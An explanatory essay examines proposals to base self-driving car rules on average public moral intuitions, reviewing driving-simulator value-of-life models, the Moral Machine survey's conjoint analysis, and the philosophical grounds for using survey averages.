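# Average Human Moral Intuitions as a Standard for Machine Behaviour

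## What it would mean to take public intuition as the standard

A self-driving vehicle follows rules that someone set before any emergency arose. Since the mid-2010s, psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers have asked members of the public what those rules should be. They have put people in simulated crashes, collected millions of answers to dilemmas posted online and fitted statistical models to the results. Some of them have proposed that vehicles should act as the models predict people would want. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, describes a similar proposal for the algorithms that match kidney donors with patients.

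Consider a car that cannot stop in time and must either keep to its lane, almost certainly killing a dog, or swerve and miss the dog, with a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person. Somebody has to decide how the car's algorithm should handle such a case before the car leaves the factory. *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios* (Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues, 2017), a driving-simulator study, asks what the algorithm should do.

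The seventh rule of a German government commission on automated driving, issued in 2017, gives the protection of human life top priority over other animal life in dilemma situations, as *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports. Read strictly and extended from death to injury, the rule would require a car to kill a dog rather than put a person at risk, whether that risk was 5 per cent or 0.05 per cent. Yet anyone who overtakes a cyclist accepts a slight risk to a person to save a few seconds. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) asked participants to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury influenced their choice. So somebody must decide how small a risk to a person is acceptable, and one suggestion is to take that threshold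 from the public.

### One driver and a whole fleet

A driver who meets a dog in the road has perhaps a second to react, an incomplete view and nobody to consult. If she chooses badly, other people usually hold back from blaming her, which Sütfeld and colleagues attribute to her lack of time and knowledge. The engineer who writes the rule has neither excuse, because she can spend months on it, read the research and listen to objections. She must also be explicit, because the software will do something when the case arises, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

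A manufacturer's choice also differs from a driver's in scale. A driver who swerves for the dog has a 19 in 20 chance of hurting nobody, and she will probably never face the choice again. If a manufacturer's cars meet the same situation 1,000 times and always swerve, the manufacturer should expect about 50 injured people and about 1,000 dogs saved. If the cases are independent, the chance that nobody gets hurt is already below 1 per cent after the first hundred. The manufacturer, unlike the driver, can therefore predict roughly how much harm its choice will cause.

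The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, shows how a choice that seems reasonable for one driver can look unreasonable when a designer makes it for many cars. She imagines a car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway, approaching a person stumbling at the roadside. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of colliding with a car coming up from behind and killing the two people in it. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes. Thoma thinks that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people, and she sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But if a designer sets a policy for 100,000 such cases, staying in the lane would kill about 300 people and changing lanes about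 200, with only about a 0.7 per cent chance that changing lanes kills more than 250.

A self-driving car can reasonably stand in for the individual who would otherwise have been driving, or for the designer or regulator who controls thousands of cars. Thoma (2021), in *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf*, does not think it obvious which of them the car should represent. This creates a difficulty for anyone who wants to consult the public, because "What should this car do?" and "What should every car do in cases like this?" are separate questions, and one person may answer them differently.

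### Four things a researcher might measure

Most of the experiments derive from two imaginary cases. In the trolley case, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Either action kills one person and saves five, yet about nine people in ten say they would divert the trolley, while only a minority say they would push the stranger. Researchers call the option that harms fewer people the utilitarian choice, after the theory that judges acts by the total welfare they produce, but choosing it doesn't show that a person reasoned from that theory.

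Psychologists disagree about why the answers differ. One prominent explanation is that pushing takes personal force and uses the stranger's death as a means, whereas the death on the side track is a by-product. Whatever the reason, people respond to how a death comes about as well as to how many die, often before they can name a principle that would justify the difference.

A moral intuition is a quick moral verdict on a case, reached without conscious reasoning. A considered judgement is a moral verdict that a person keeps after informed and unhurried thought. A stated preference is what a person says should be done in a hypothetical case, and behaviour is what the person does when the case is real.

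A person's intuition, stated preference, behaviour and considered judgement can differ even about a single case, such as whether a car should swerve to miss a dog at some risk to a person. Suppose a woman sees a picture of the dog in the headlights and immediately feels that the car must miss it. That is her intuition. On a questionnaire, she then chooses to protect the person, because she believes that people come before animals and that this is the proper thing to say. That is her stated preference. A year later a dog runs out in front of her own car. She brakes hard, has no time to turn the wheel, and hits it. Her behaviour matches her questionnaire answer, but it expressed no verdict about dogs or people. Later, someone tells her how badly a person is likely to be hurt at various speeds and how often a fleet would meet the case, and she has an afternoon to think. She decides that the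 car should swerve if the likely injury is a bruise and stay in its lane if it is anything worse, a rule that appeared in none of her earlier responses. That is her considered judgement, at least until she learns something new.

Experiments have found gaps of this sort with human victims. In surveys reported by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), participants morally preferred cars that sacrifice their passengers to save a greater number of pedestrians. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) recounts that these respondents would nevertheless rather not travel in such cars themselves. Both findings rest on what people said, so they show a gap between what respondents think is right and what they expect of themselves, but they don't measure behaviour.

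"The public's intuitions" is a loose name for whatever a study recorded. A driving simulator records something close to behaviour, though participants know the scene is virtual. An online dilemma records stated preferences, which may come from intuition or long deliberation. Considered judgements take the most work to collect. Philosophers reach them through reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements about cases to each other until they cohere. Researchers disagree about which of these a self-driving car should follow. Sütfeld and colleagues want rules based on decisions people make in the same context as the car. Keeling (2017), in a commentary on their study, argues that designers do not face the pressure of that context and can fairly be expected to supply an informed moral judgement.

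### Four claims

In an interview about the simulator study, *Self Driving Cars Can Be Programmed To Make Moral Decisions*, the researchers asked whether cars should follow a "population mean" in moral values or the decisions of a small group of experts. Someone who prefers the population mean could be making any of four claims.

1. The average answer makes an action right.
2. The average answer is evidence of what is right.
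3. People's views have political authority, whether or not they are right.
4. The data only supply starting values for a rule, or a prediction of what the public will accept.

"Average" here means any procedure that turns many answers into one, such as a mean, a majority or something more elaborate. Suppose that under such a procedure the public prefers to spare the dog, with 80 per cent in favour.

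On claim 1, sparing the dog is right because 80 per cent favour it, and the same swerve would be wrong if only 20 per cent did. There is no further fact that the majority could have missed, and if opinion shifts, what is right shifts with it. Claim 1 therefore needs a theory on which rightness ultimately depends on people's responses. One candidate is the form of moral relativism that identifies what is right in a community with what its members approve. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, use the term "moral relativism" for the option of giving a machine the moral values of one particular individual or group. Another candidate is a utilitarian theory. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) considers it as a way of understanding the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide imaginary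 crashes. On this theory, the actions that the data favour would be ethical because they maximise utility. A defender of claim 1 would also have to say whose responses count and which of the four kinds of response determines what is right. Keeling offers, as one possible reading of the simulator study, a version in which snap judgements do.

Under claim 2, the right answer does not depend on public opinion, but opinion is evidence of it. In Robinson's example, Alice thinks the cinema is open and Bob thinks it is closed. A machine with no other information might put the chance that it is open at one half. Once the cinema is confirmed to be closed, Alice's belief should no longer affect the machine's decision. Likewise, a sound argument against swerving would outweigh the 80 per cent figure, however many people it represented. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes this approach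 as using survey data as a proxy for moral facts, and *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) looks for ways to combine opinions so that the result is as close as possible to an approximate ethical truth.

The average is good evidence only if three things are true: there is a right answer that does not depend on the poll, people are more likely to find it than to miss it, and their mistakes are largely independent, so that they cancel out. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that individual moral errors may be "washed out in the aggregate". The result is very sensitive to the second condition. If 101 people answer independently and each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If each has a 45 per cent chance, that falls to about 16 per cent, and adding more people makes it worse. The second condition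 also requires moral questions to differ from physics, where, as Robinson observes, a popular vote would be expected to produce an inaccurate "folk physics".

Claim 3 gives public opinion an authority like that of a statute, which can oblige even people who believe, perhaps correctly, that it is unwise. The view of the 80 per cent would remain binding even after someone had shown it to be mistaken, until the public changed its mind or a proper procedure overrode it. Robinson illustrates this with two people planning a holiday together, one of whom wants to ski and the other to snorkel. Neither is mistaken, and they need a fair way to decide. She adds that compromise may be the proper response even where, unlike in the holiday case, there is a fact about who is right.

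Claim 3 requires that the right to make the rule belong to the public, rather than the manufacturer or the owner, and that the people it affects have a fair say in it. *What should AI see?* (2022) finds an ethical role for surveys along these lines, as part of inclusive deliberation with the wider public. The claim also requires that an answer given to researchers carry some of the authority of a vote, which is easy to overlook. The proposal in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) depends on this condition if it belongs under claim 3. The proposed system learns a model of each respondent's preferences from answers on the Moral Machine website. When every technical and legal way out of a crash has failed, it applies a voting rule to the models' predictions. Robinson classes the proposal as a compromise, but *Moral Dilemmas for Moral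 Machines* treats it as using survey data as a proxy for moral facts, which would move it to claim 2.

Claim 4 is the most modest, since the standard comes from elsewhere. In *Response*, their reply to Keeling, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2018) deny that they want cars to copy human behaviour unreflectively. Higher-order rules would set the direction, measured choices would provide initial numbers, and designers could then change the numbers or remove a factor to satisfy the law or a moral theory. In the dog example, a principle might allow very slight risks to people for an animal's sake, and the data would suggest how small a risk must be to count as "very slight". This approach requires measurements stable enough to be worth correcting and a principle settled enough to correct them.

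The other half of claim 4 concerns acceptance, so people's answers must predict whether they will buy, ride in and tolerate on the road real cars that follow the rule. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that many scholars regard common-sense moral judgements as essential to public trust in automated vehicles. Awad and colleagues argue that even a solution on which all ethicists agreed would be useless if citizens rejected it and stayed with ordinary cars. They still allow governments to go against the majority. Their respondents strongly preferred to spare the young, while the German commission's ninth rule prohibits distinctions by age. Awad and colleagues leave policymakers free to side with the commission, provided that they can explain the decision and are ready for the backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

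## How a driving simulator produces a value-of-life scale

Designers who want to take starting values for a car's rules from the public need a way to turn people's choices into numbers. Sütfeld and colleagues did this with choices people made while driving a virtual car. They used a value-of-life model, a statistical model that gives each kind of possible victim one number and predicts choices from the difference between the numbers.

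### Nine choices at the wheel

The experimenters recruited 105 people aged 18 to 60, of whom 76 were men. Most were university students or visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove a simulated car down a two-lane suburban road. They could change lanes with the arrow keys but could not brake. Two obstacles then appeared out of fog, one in each lane. The controls stopped responding about 15 metres before impact, and the screen went black just before the collision.

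This is a forced choice, a question with only two options and no way to call them equal. A participant who thought a goat and a boar equally worth saving still had to run over one of them.

The 17 obstacles were inanimate objects, animals, single people and groups. An empty lane served as an eighteenth, which makes 153 possible pairs. Each participant drove nine trials with about 4 seconds to choose and nine with 1 second, and usually met each obstacle once in each set. The researchers excluded one person who had partly misunderstood the task, and three whose choices were the opposite of the model's prediction more than half the time. That left 101 people and 909 trials at each time limit, or about six trials for each pair. Excluding people who disagreed with the model makes its fit look better, but only slightly, because they were three people out of 104.

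### From choices to coefficients

The researchers compared three models, all of them logistic regressions, which convert a score X into a probability. The probability that a participant drives in the left lane, and so hits whatever stands there, is

p(left) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X))

A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, a score of 1 gives 73 per cent and a score of 2 gives 88 per cent. The models differ in how they calculate X.

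The pairing model has a separate coefficient for each of the 153 pairs, one for the car's starting lane and one for any general preference for the left or the right. It essentially records how often participants chose each obstacle over each of the others, so its rankings can be circular. When participants had 4 seconds to choose, the model ranked the goat above the boar, the boar above the deer and the deer above the goat.

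The obstacle model is the value-of-life model proper. It gives each obstacle a single coefficient, v, and calculates

X = v(right obstacle) − v(left obstacle) + starting-lane term + lane-preference term

The more valuable the obstacle on the right, the more likely the participant is to drive on the left. The ranking cannot be circular, because if a goat ranks above a boar and the boar ranks above a deer, the goat must also rank above the deer.

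The cluster model has one coefficient for each category of obstacle. The researchers sorted the obstacles by how often participants had spared them, and in the 4-second condition the best sorting had five categories: the empty lane, objects, animals, single humans, and groups. A man, a woman and a child therefore all have the same value, so the model can predict a choice between them only from the lanes they are in.

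| Model | Parameters | BIC, 4 s | Accuracy, 4 s | BIC, 1 s | Accuracy, 1 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | 155 | 1349.1 | 89.33% | 1563.6 | 78.77% |
| Obstacle | 20 | 556.8 | 91.64% | 770.8 | 80.75% |
| Cluster | 7 | 497.2 | 91.20% | 691.4 | 80.53% |

To measure accuracy, the researchers fit each model to nine-tenths of the trials and calculate the share of choices it predicts correctly in the rest. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) scores how well a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter, with lower scores being better. With 909 trials, each parameter adds about 6.8 points. The pairing model's 135 extra parameters therefore add about 920 points, while its closer fit lowers the score by only about 127.

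One number per obstacle thus describes these choices better than a separate number for every pair, which is the comparison Sütfeld and colleagues set out to make. An accuracy above 90 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, though, because the cluster model reaches 91.20 per cent without distinguishing children from men. Most of the predictable pattern in these data is that people would rather hit an object than an animal, and an animal than a person.

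### The boy, the man and the woman

In the 4-second condition, the boy's coefficient was 2.76 and the man's was 2.12. Ignoring the lane terms, the difference of 0.64 gives a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.64)), or 65.5 per cent, that a participant choosing between the boy and the man spares the boy.

The woman's coefficient was 1.79, so the model predicts that a participant choosing between her and the man will spare the man 58 per cent of the time. But participants hit the man in four of the five trials that paired them. Both results can come from the same data because a coefficient reflects every trial in which an obstacle appears. Each obstacle appeared in about 100 trials, and the man and the woman were paired in only five. Those five trials don't refute the model, because even if its prediction were exactly right, participants would hit the man in at least four of five such trials about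 10 per cent of the time.

The study does not justify ranking the man and the woman, and even the boy's lead is uncertain. The cluster model, which gives all single humans the same value, had the better BIC, so the researchers rejected their own hypothesis that distinctions within a category, such as age, would matter. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, a review of 29 papers by Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), nevertheless lists a preference for the young over the old among the study's findings. The original paper reports only "hints" of such an order, which the researchers expected to become clearer with more data.

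That expectation was reasonable. The obstacle model's 13 extra coefficients improve the fit by about 29 points but add a BIC penalty of about 89. Under the more lenient Akaike Information Criterion, the penalty is 2 points per parameter, or 26 in all, so the obstacle model would have scored slightly better. The data are too thin to support ranking people by age or sex, but they don't show that participants were indifferent to either.

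The coefficient for the starting lane had a magnitude of 0.47, which Sütfeld and colleagues interpret as a reluctance to change lanes. Between two obstacles of equal value, it corresponds to a 62 per cent chance of staying in the lane. The lane in which the car happened to start therefore affected choices more than the difference in value between the man and the woman, and nearly as much as the difference between the man and the boy.

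The 65.5 per cent could also mean either that everyone wavers and spares the boy about two times in three, or that about two-thirds of people would always spare him and the rest never would. The researchers pooled all the trials and ignored differences between participants, so their model cannot separate wavering from disagreement. The difference matters to a car designer because people who waver might accept either rule, but if people are divided, a third of the public might firmly reject a rule that favours boys.

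### What happens when time runs short

The range of the coefficients shrank by half when participants had 1 second to choose instead of 4. The trials with an empty lane suggest that this happened because participants made more mistakes when hurried, not necessarily because they cared less about the difference between a person and a traffic obstacle.

When one lane is empty there is no dilemma, so the researchers counted hitting the only obstacle as a slip. Participants made this slip in 2.8 per cent of such trials with 4 seconds and in 12.0 per cent with 1 second. The coefficients are given in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. In that unit, the preference for the empty lane falls by 44 per cent, from about 3.5 to about 2.0, although participants presumably still thought it better to hit nothing.

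A logistic coefficient combines the strength of a preference with how reliably the person expresses it. If every preference doubled in strength and the noise doubled too, the predictions would stay the same. Sütfeld and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data whether hurried moral decisions are less clear-cut or merely contain more mistakes. Participants changed lanes more often under time pressure, about 1.04 times per trial against 0.82, so slowness alone does not explain the errors. The researchers argue that the result supports letting algorithms decide when time is very short.

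A shrunken scale would not matter for a car that always spares the higher-ranked obstacle, as long as the order stayed the same. But the order became less secure under pressure, when the best grouping had only four clusters and these no longer matched the obvious categories. If the size of the gaps also counts, a designer has to choose which condition's gaps to use, and that partly means choosing how many mistakes to build in.

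### Why a coefficient cannot be multiplied by a risk

The scale's coefficients can't be multiplied by probabilities to decide cases involving risk. For example, if a car can save a dog only by taking a 5 per cent risk of injuring a person, one can't decide what it should do by multiplying the person's value by 0.05 and comparing the result with the dog's value.

With invented values of 0.5 for the dog and 4 for a person, the car should swerve to save the dog, because five per cent of 4 is 0.2, which is less than 0.5. Subtracting 0.4 from both values leaves 0.1 and 3.6. Five per cent of 3.6 is 0.18, which is more than 0.1, so the car should now hit the dog. Both sets of values predict exactly the same choices in the simulator, because only differences enter the formula, so the data can't be used to choose between them. The verdict therefore depends on a zero point that somebody picked for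 convenience. For the same reason, coefficients of 2.76 for a boy and 2.12 for a man don't mean that a boy is worth 1.3 men.

Setting the empty lane to zero would remove that ambiguity but leave a worse one. The difference between two coefficients gives the log-odds of choosing one option over the other, so it measures how reliably people make that choice. Nearly everyone would rather hit one traffic cone than two, so the log-odds would be very large even though little is at stake. If nearly everyone spares a person over a dog, the difference in value may be immense or merely obvious.

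To learn how much of one harm people would accept to avoid another, a researcher has to vary the amounts. A survey by Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, which Sütfeld and colleagues describe, asked people to choose between road-safety measures that would save different numbers of people of different ages. The number of life-years saved mattered most to respondents, and their answers yielded a value for each age group. Researchers have to vary risks in the same way. In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, the chances of injury to the driver and to the pedestrians varied, and according to Pucci and Gagliardi, the choices followed a linear function of the two. Sütfeld and colleagues note that a regression can include such probabilities as extra factors. But every collision in their own simulator was certain, so their coefficients don't measure how people discount an uncertain one.

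### More answers to each question

A later experiment at the same university, Osnabrück in Germany, partly made up for the shortage of data. The experimenters tested 216 people, a third of them at the city hall and a vehicle inspection office, and excluded 27 who stopped early or failed the training. Two-thirds of the remaining 189 were men, and the average age was 24. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* (Bergmann et al., 2018) and *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber et al., 2017) both analyse these 189 people, although Pucci and Gagliardi's review lists them as separate studies.

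Every participant faced each dilemma once, so each dilemma has 189 answers, compared with about six for each pair in the earlier study. Participants had 4 seconds to choose. The victims were all male so that sex would not affect the comparison. When one man stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, participants spared the larger group in 95.4 per cent of trials.

Age now made a clear difference. About 90 per cent spared a child rather than a man, 91 per cent a child rather than an elderly man, and 72 per cent a man rather than an elderly man. These figures allow a rough test of the value-of-life arithmetic. If each victim had a single value, the log-odds of sparing the child over the man (about 2.2) and the man over the elderly man (about 0.9) should add up to the log-odds of sparing the child over the elderly man. That sum predicts that 96 per cent would spare the child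 over the elderly man, but only 91 per cent did.

The prediction is further off for a kneeling man. Participants spared him over a standing man 62 per cent of the time. Combined with the other figures, this predicts that they would spare him over an elderly man 81 per cent of the time, but they did so only 67 per cent of the time. A likely reason is that the percentages combine people who decide differently. Some always protect the younger person and others never do, whether the age gap is small or large. Their choices don't change as the gap widens, so adding up the averages overstates how far opinion shifts.

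The two papers also give different reasons for including the kneeling man. Faulhaber and colleagues included him because he was as short as the child, to check that participants were not simply sparing small figures. Bergmann and colleagues treat him as more likely to be seriously injured, since his head is lower. Participants' choices are consistent with either explanation. Faulhaber and colleagues suggest that participants may have been weighing healthy years of life lost, including the chance of death. If so, the number attached to a victim would not measure the value of a life. Some participants said afterwards that the car, at 36 kilometres an hour, was too slow to kill anyone.

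### Drivers who sacrifice themselves, and drivers who don't

In six trials on a mountain road, participants could drive into a group of two to seven men or steer into a chasm. They chose the chasm in 52 per cent of trials with a group of two, 57 per cent with three, 63 per cent with four and roughly 70 per cent with five or more. Faulhaber and colleagues fitted a curve to these percentages, placed the turning point between four and five, and concluded that people are consistently willing to sacrifice themselves for five or more.

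When Bergmann and colleagues analysed participants individually, they found that some 39 per cent always chose the chasm and 20 per cent never did. Only 17 per cent sacrificed themselves above some group size and not below it, and the remaining 24 per cent fitted no clear pattern. A value-of-life model fitted to the pooled choices would make the driver's own life worth roughly two strangers' lives, because participants split almost evenly at that group size. Yet only 4.8 per cent switched between groups of two and three, so the average describes a trade-off that most participants did not make.

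In comments about the car's speed, some participants said they drove into the group because they expected to injure people without killing them, whereas the chasm looked fatal. Because the chasm was virtual, driving into it put no one in real danger. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* also covers an experiment with 15 participants in which no one chose self-sacrifice, so the rate of self-sacrifice may depend heavily on the design.

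The last set of dilemmas put one man on a sidewalk and two to seven people in the street. Participants drove onto the sidewalk in 85 per cent of trials to save two people and in about 92 per cent to save three or more. Without a sidewalk, the figure for saving two had been 96 per cent, so the sidewalk gave the man a little protection.

Most participants went against the German ethics commission on age, sidewalks and self-sacrifice. The commission prohibits distinguishing between people by age, sacrificing people who played no part in creating the danger, and programming a car to sacrifice its passengers. Bergmann and colleagues want the commission's reasons presented to the public, and its rules reconsidered if people remain unconvinced. They do not conclude that the commission is wrong, and they think neither intuitions nor political concerns should settle the matter alone.

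### The same dilemma in words and in a headset

A questionnaire is cheaper than a virtual-reality study, so the headset is unnecessary if both produce the same scale. In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) tested whether they do in two experiments. In the first, 85 people each made 20 choices in a realistic street scene and 20 in a version that replaced the scene with text and simple markers. About half used a headset and had around 4 seconds per choice, while the others used an ordinary screen and had no time limit. In the second, 93 people made both kinds of choice in a headset, with either about 4 seconds or less than 2 for each.

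The broad pattern hardly changed. Across the conditions, participants spared children in about 90 per cent of cases, elderly people in about 10 per cent and females in about 60 per cent. Male and female participants favoured sparing females to much the same degree. In the 2017 study, the obstacle model had a higher coefficient for the man than for the woman, but that order did not hold once there were more human pairs to compare.

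The coefficients are much larger than the earlier ones. Being young was worth 9.5 in the first experiment and 8.1 in the second, whereas the gap between boy and man had been 0.64 two years earlier. The increase does not measure a change in concern for children, because the model and the mix of trials also changed. The 2019 model is hierarchical, so it estimates each participant's own coefficients as well as the average. A person who always spares the child gets a very large coefficient, and a separate measure of spread captures disagreement between people, so it does not pull the average down. A value-of-life coefficient therefore has meaning only within the model and set of trials that produced it, and cannot be carried over to another study.

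Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure much the same thing. That is fair for the main preferences, but some of the evidence is inconclusive. For example, the headset's estimated effect on the value of elderly people was 2.0, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.9 to 5.0, so the effect could be sizeable. In the second experiment, participants valued elderly people clearly more in the realistic scene than in text. The word "elderly" may make age stand out more than a picture does, or the pictures may have been unclear, since some participants said they needed longer to tell the old figures from the younger adults. In the 2017 study, each obstacle had only one 3D model, so the dog's coefficient may partly reflect how that model looked.

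Severe time pressure again weakened the preferences about age. With about 4 seconds to answer, however, the researchers found no systematic difference from unlimited time. Even without a deadline, participants gave 72 per cent of their answers within that limit in the text version and 82 per cent in the realistic scene.

### Newer experiments

Later simulator studies show the effect of very short deadlines more clearly. Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, gave drivers 2 seconds. Pucci and Gagliardi report that there were 32 drivers, and that only 43 per cent hit one pedestrian when the alternative was hitting five. When the alternative to hitting five was hitting nobody, only 62.5 per cent avoided the five. No moral theory recommends hitting five people instead of nobody, so many drivers must have failed to see the way out or to take it in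 time. The 43 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that drivers rejected saving the greater number. Samuel and colleagues also found that hurried drivers looked less often to the left and right of the crosswalk. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas*, a simulator study of 31 undergraduates, found that more time led to more utilitarian choices, and that participants preferred steering right to steering left.

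The meaning of "time pressure" varies between studies. In *Who Should We Choose to Sacrifice, Self or Pedestrian?* (2023), the hurried participants had 5 seconds, longer than the relaxed ones in Osnabrück, and the others had 30. Pucci and Gagliardi report in their review that the 60 participants mostly sacrificed themselves, especially for children and female pedestrians, and did so more often when hurried. They also describe an experiment by Zhou and Zhu in which 88 people drove in virtual reality, some after a task designed to make them think like parents. The primed participants hit the child less often than the others, but only when they had to choose fast. The preference for children appears in almost all this work, but its strength depends on the deadline and on what participants were thinking about beforehand.

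*Goodness behind a wheel* (2026), the newest study, complicates the finding that text and simulation agree. It used everyday incidents, such as a parent on the school run who either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red. In its first experiment, 457 professional ethicists read about the incidents or watched them as computer-generated video, then rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. Viewers rated drivers who obeyed the traffic rule 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke it, while readers rated the obedient drivers 1.37 points lower than the rule-breakers. A collision at the end of the drive changed readers' ratings by almost 2 points but barely affected viewers' ratings.

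These participants rated someone else's driving instead of steering, so the result does not directly contradict the 2019 comparison. Text and video may also have given them different information, since a reader can imagine a good reason for running the light that a viewer cannot see. The lane-choice studies show little except who stands where, and their agreement across formats may depend on that. Virtual versions of the footbridge case have also produced large differences from text. Cars spend far more time at yellow lights than in front of two unavoidable victims. At the yellow light, showing a video instead of a paragraph reversed the experts' average verdict on obeying the rule.

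## How online surveys produce average preferences for machines

The driving-simulator studies had at most a few hundred participants each, too few to test many kinds of victim at once or to compare countries. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put similar dilemmas on a public website, the Moral Machine. By December 2017, about 2.3 million visitors from 233 countries and territories had made almost 40 million decisions. Awad and colleagues condensed those decisions into nine averages. Other researchers now compare language models against these averages.

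### Thirteen crashes

In every dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. One picture shows the car staying on course and killing one group, and the other shows it swerving and killing a different group. Each group has one to five characters from a cast of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor is asked "What should the self-driving car do?" and must click on one of the pictures, a forced choice like the one in the simulator. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format makes people seem to favour unequal treatment more than they do.

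A session consists of 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six preferences, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more characters or fewer, the young or the old, women or men, the fit or the overweight, and people of higher or lower social status. The software matches the two groups in these dilemmas closely. In a dilemma about sex, for example, it might match a girl and a female athlete with a boy and a male athlete. In a dilemma about numbers, the larger group contains the same characters as the smaller one plus at least one more. The remaining dilemma is entirely random.

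The software also varies which group the car kills if it stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This brings the total to nine dimensions and about 26 million possible dilemmas. Visitors almost never see the same dilemma twice, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether they would answer it the same way again.

### From choices to an average effect

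There are too many possible dilemmas to estimate a separate answer for each, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis, a survey method that varies many features at once and estimates how each affects people's choices. For each feature, it gives an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a group's probability of being spared when that feature changes.

In an invented example, eight people each face one dilemma in which a car can spare either a child or an elderly person. For four of them, the car spares the child by staying in its lane, and all four choose that. For the other four, the car has to swerve to spare the child. Two choose to swerve, and two keep the car in its lane and spare the elderly person. In total, six of the eight people spare the child.

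| How the car spares the victim | Child spared | Elderly person spared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By staying in its lane | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| By swerving | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 |

The AMCE for age is the average of the two differences, which is 0.50. In general,

AMCE = Σ p(c) × [P(spared | young, c) − P(spared | elderly, c)]

where c is a combination of the other features and p(c) is the weight of that combination. Here there are only two combinations, staying and swerving, and each has a weight of one half. The same table also gives an AMCE for staying in the lane. Staying raises the child's chance from 2 in 4 to 4 in 4 and the elderly person's from 0 in 4 to 2 in 4, so that effect is 0.50 too.

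An AMCE measures the average effect of one feature across many cases, and in any particular case other features may have the opposite effect. The AMCE for age here was 0.50 in favour of saving the child, but these eight people's answers were evenly split when the car had to swerve to do so.

The Moral Machine website combines the features of its dilemmas at random, so when researchers estimate the effect of one feature, the influence of the others evens out over millions of decisions. The method also assumes that earlier dilemmas don't affect later answers and that it makes no difference which outcome appears on which side of the screen. Awad and colleagues checked both assumptions and found only small differences.

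### Nine preferences

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives all nine effects as numbers. The last column of the table converts each into an approximate share of choices.

| Preference | AMCE | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 76% |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 75% |
| Legal over illegal crossing | 0.35 | 68% |
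| Higher over lower status | 0.35 | 68% |
| Fit over overweight | 0.16 | 58% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% |
| Staying over swerving | 0.06 | 53% |

The conversion is possible because every dilemma about age sets a younger group against an older one. Their chances of being spared must add up to 1, so a difference of 0.49 means chances of about 0.75 and 0.25. Visitors therefore spared the older group in roughly a quarter of these dilemmas. They let the people die in about a fifth of the dilemmas with pets on one side, though not necessarily because they valued the pets more. Some may have been punishing jaywalkers or following a simple rule, such as never swerving, which Awad and colleagues expressly allowed for.

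The effect for status, which compares executives with homeless people, is as large as the effect for crossing legally. In the supplement to their paper, Awad and colleagues write that they do not endorse valuing some people above others and do not suggest that cars should discriminate on any of the grounds tested.

The supplement also shows how much the numbers depend on the choice of dilemmas. The researchers later added dilemmas in which both groups were of the same kind, such as young people on both sides, but left these out of the main results. They expected that including them with equal weight would halve the effects for age, sex, fitness, status and species. When both groups are young, each has a 0.5 chance of being spared. Averaging that with the 0.75 chance for young groups facing old ones gives about 0.62. For old groups, the average of 0.25 and 0.5 is about 0.38. The AMCE for age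 would therefore fall from 0.49 to about 0.25, even if respondents' preferences stayed the same.

The researchers also used the random dilemmas to compare single characters. A girl was 15 percentage points more likely to be spared than an adult man or woman, and a cat was 16 points less likely. The cat's figure is much smaller than the 0.58 for humans over pets, but the two measure different things. In a random dilemma, the lone character may face anybody, including a crowd of five, and then the character's identity often makes little difference.

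### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects separately for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They then grouped the countries whose effects were most alike, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

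The preferences for the young and for people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also strongly favoured women and fit people, and had a weaker preference than others for humans over pets. The weak preference for pedestrians and the moderate one for people crossing legally varied little across the three clusters.

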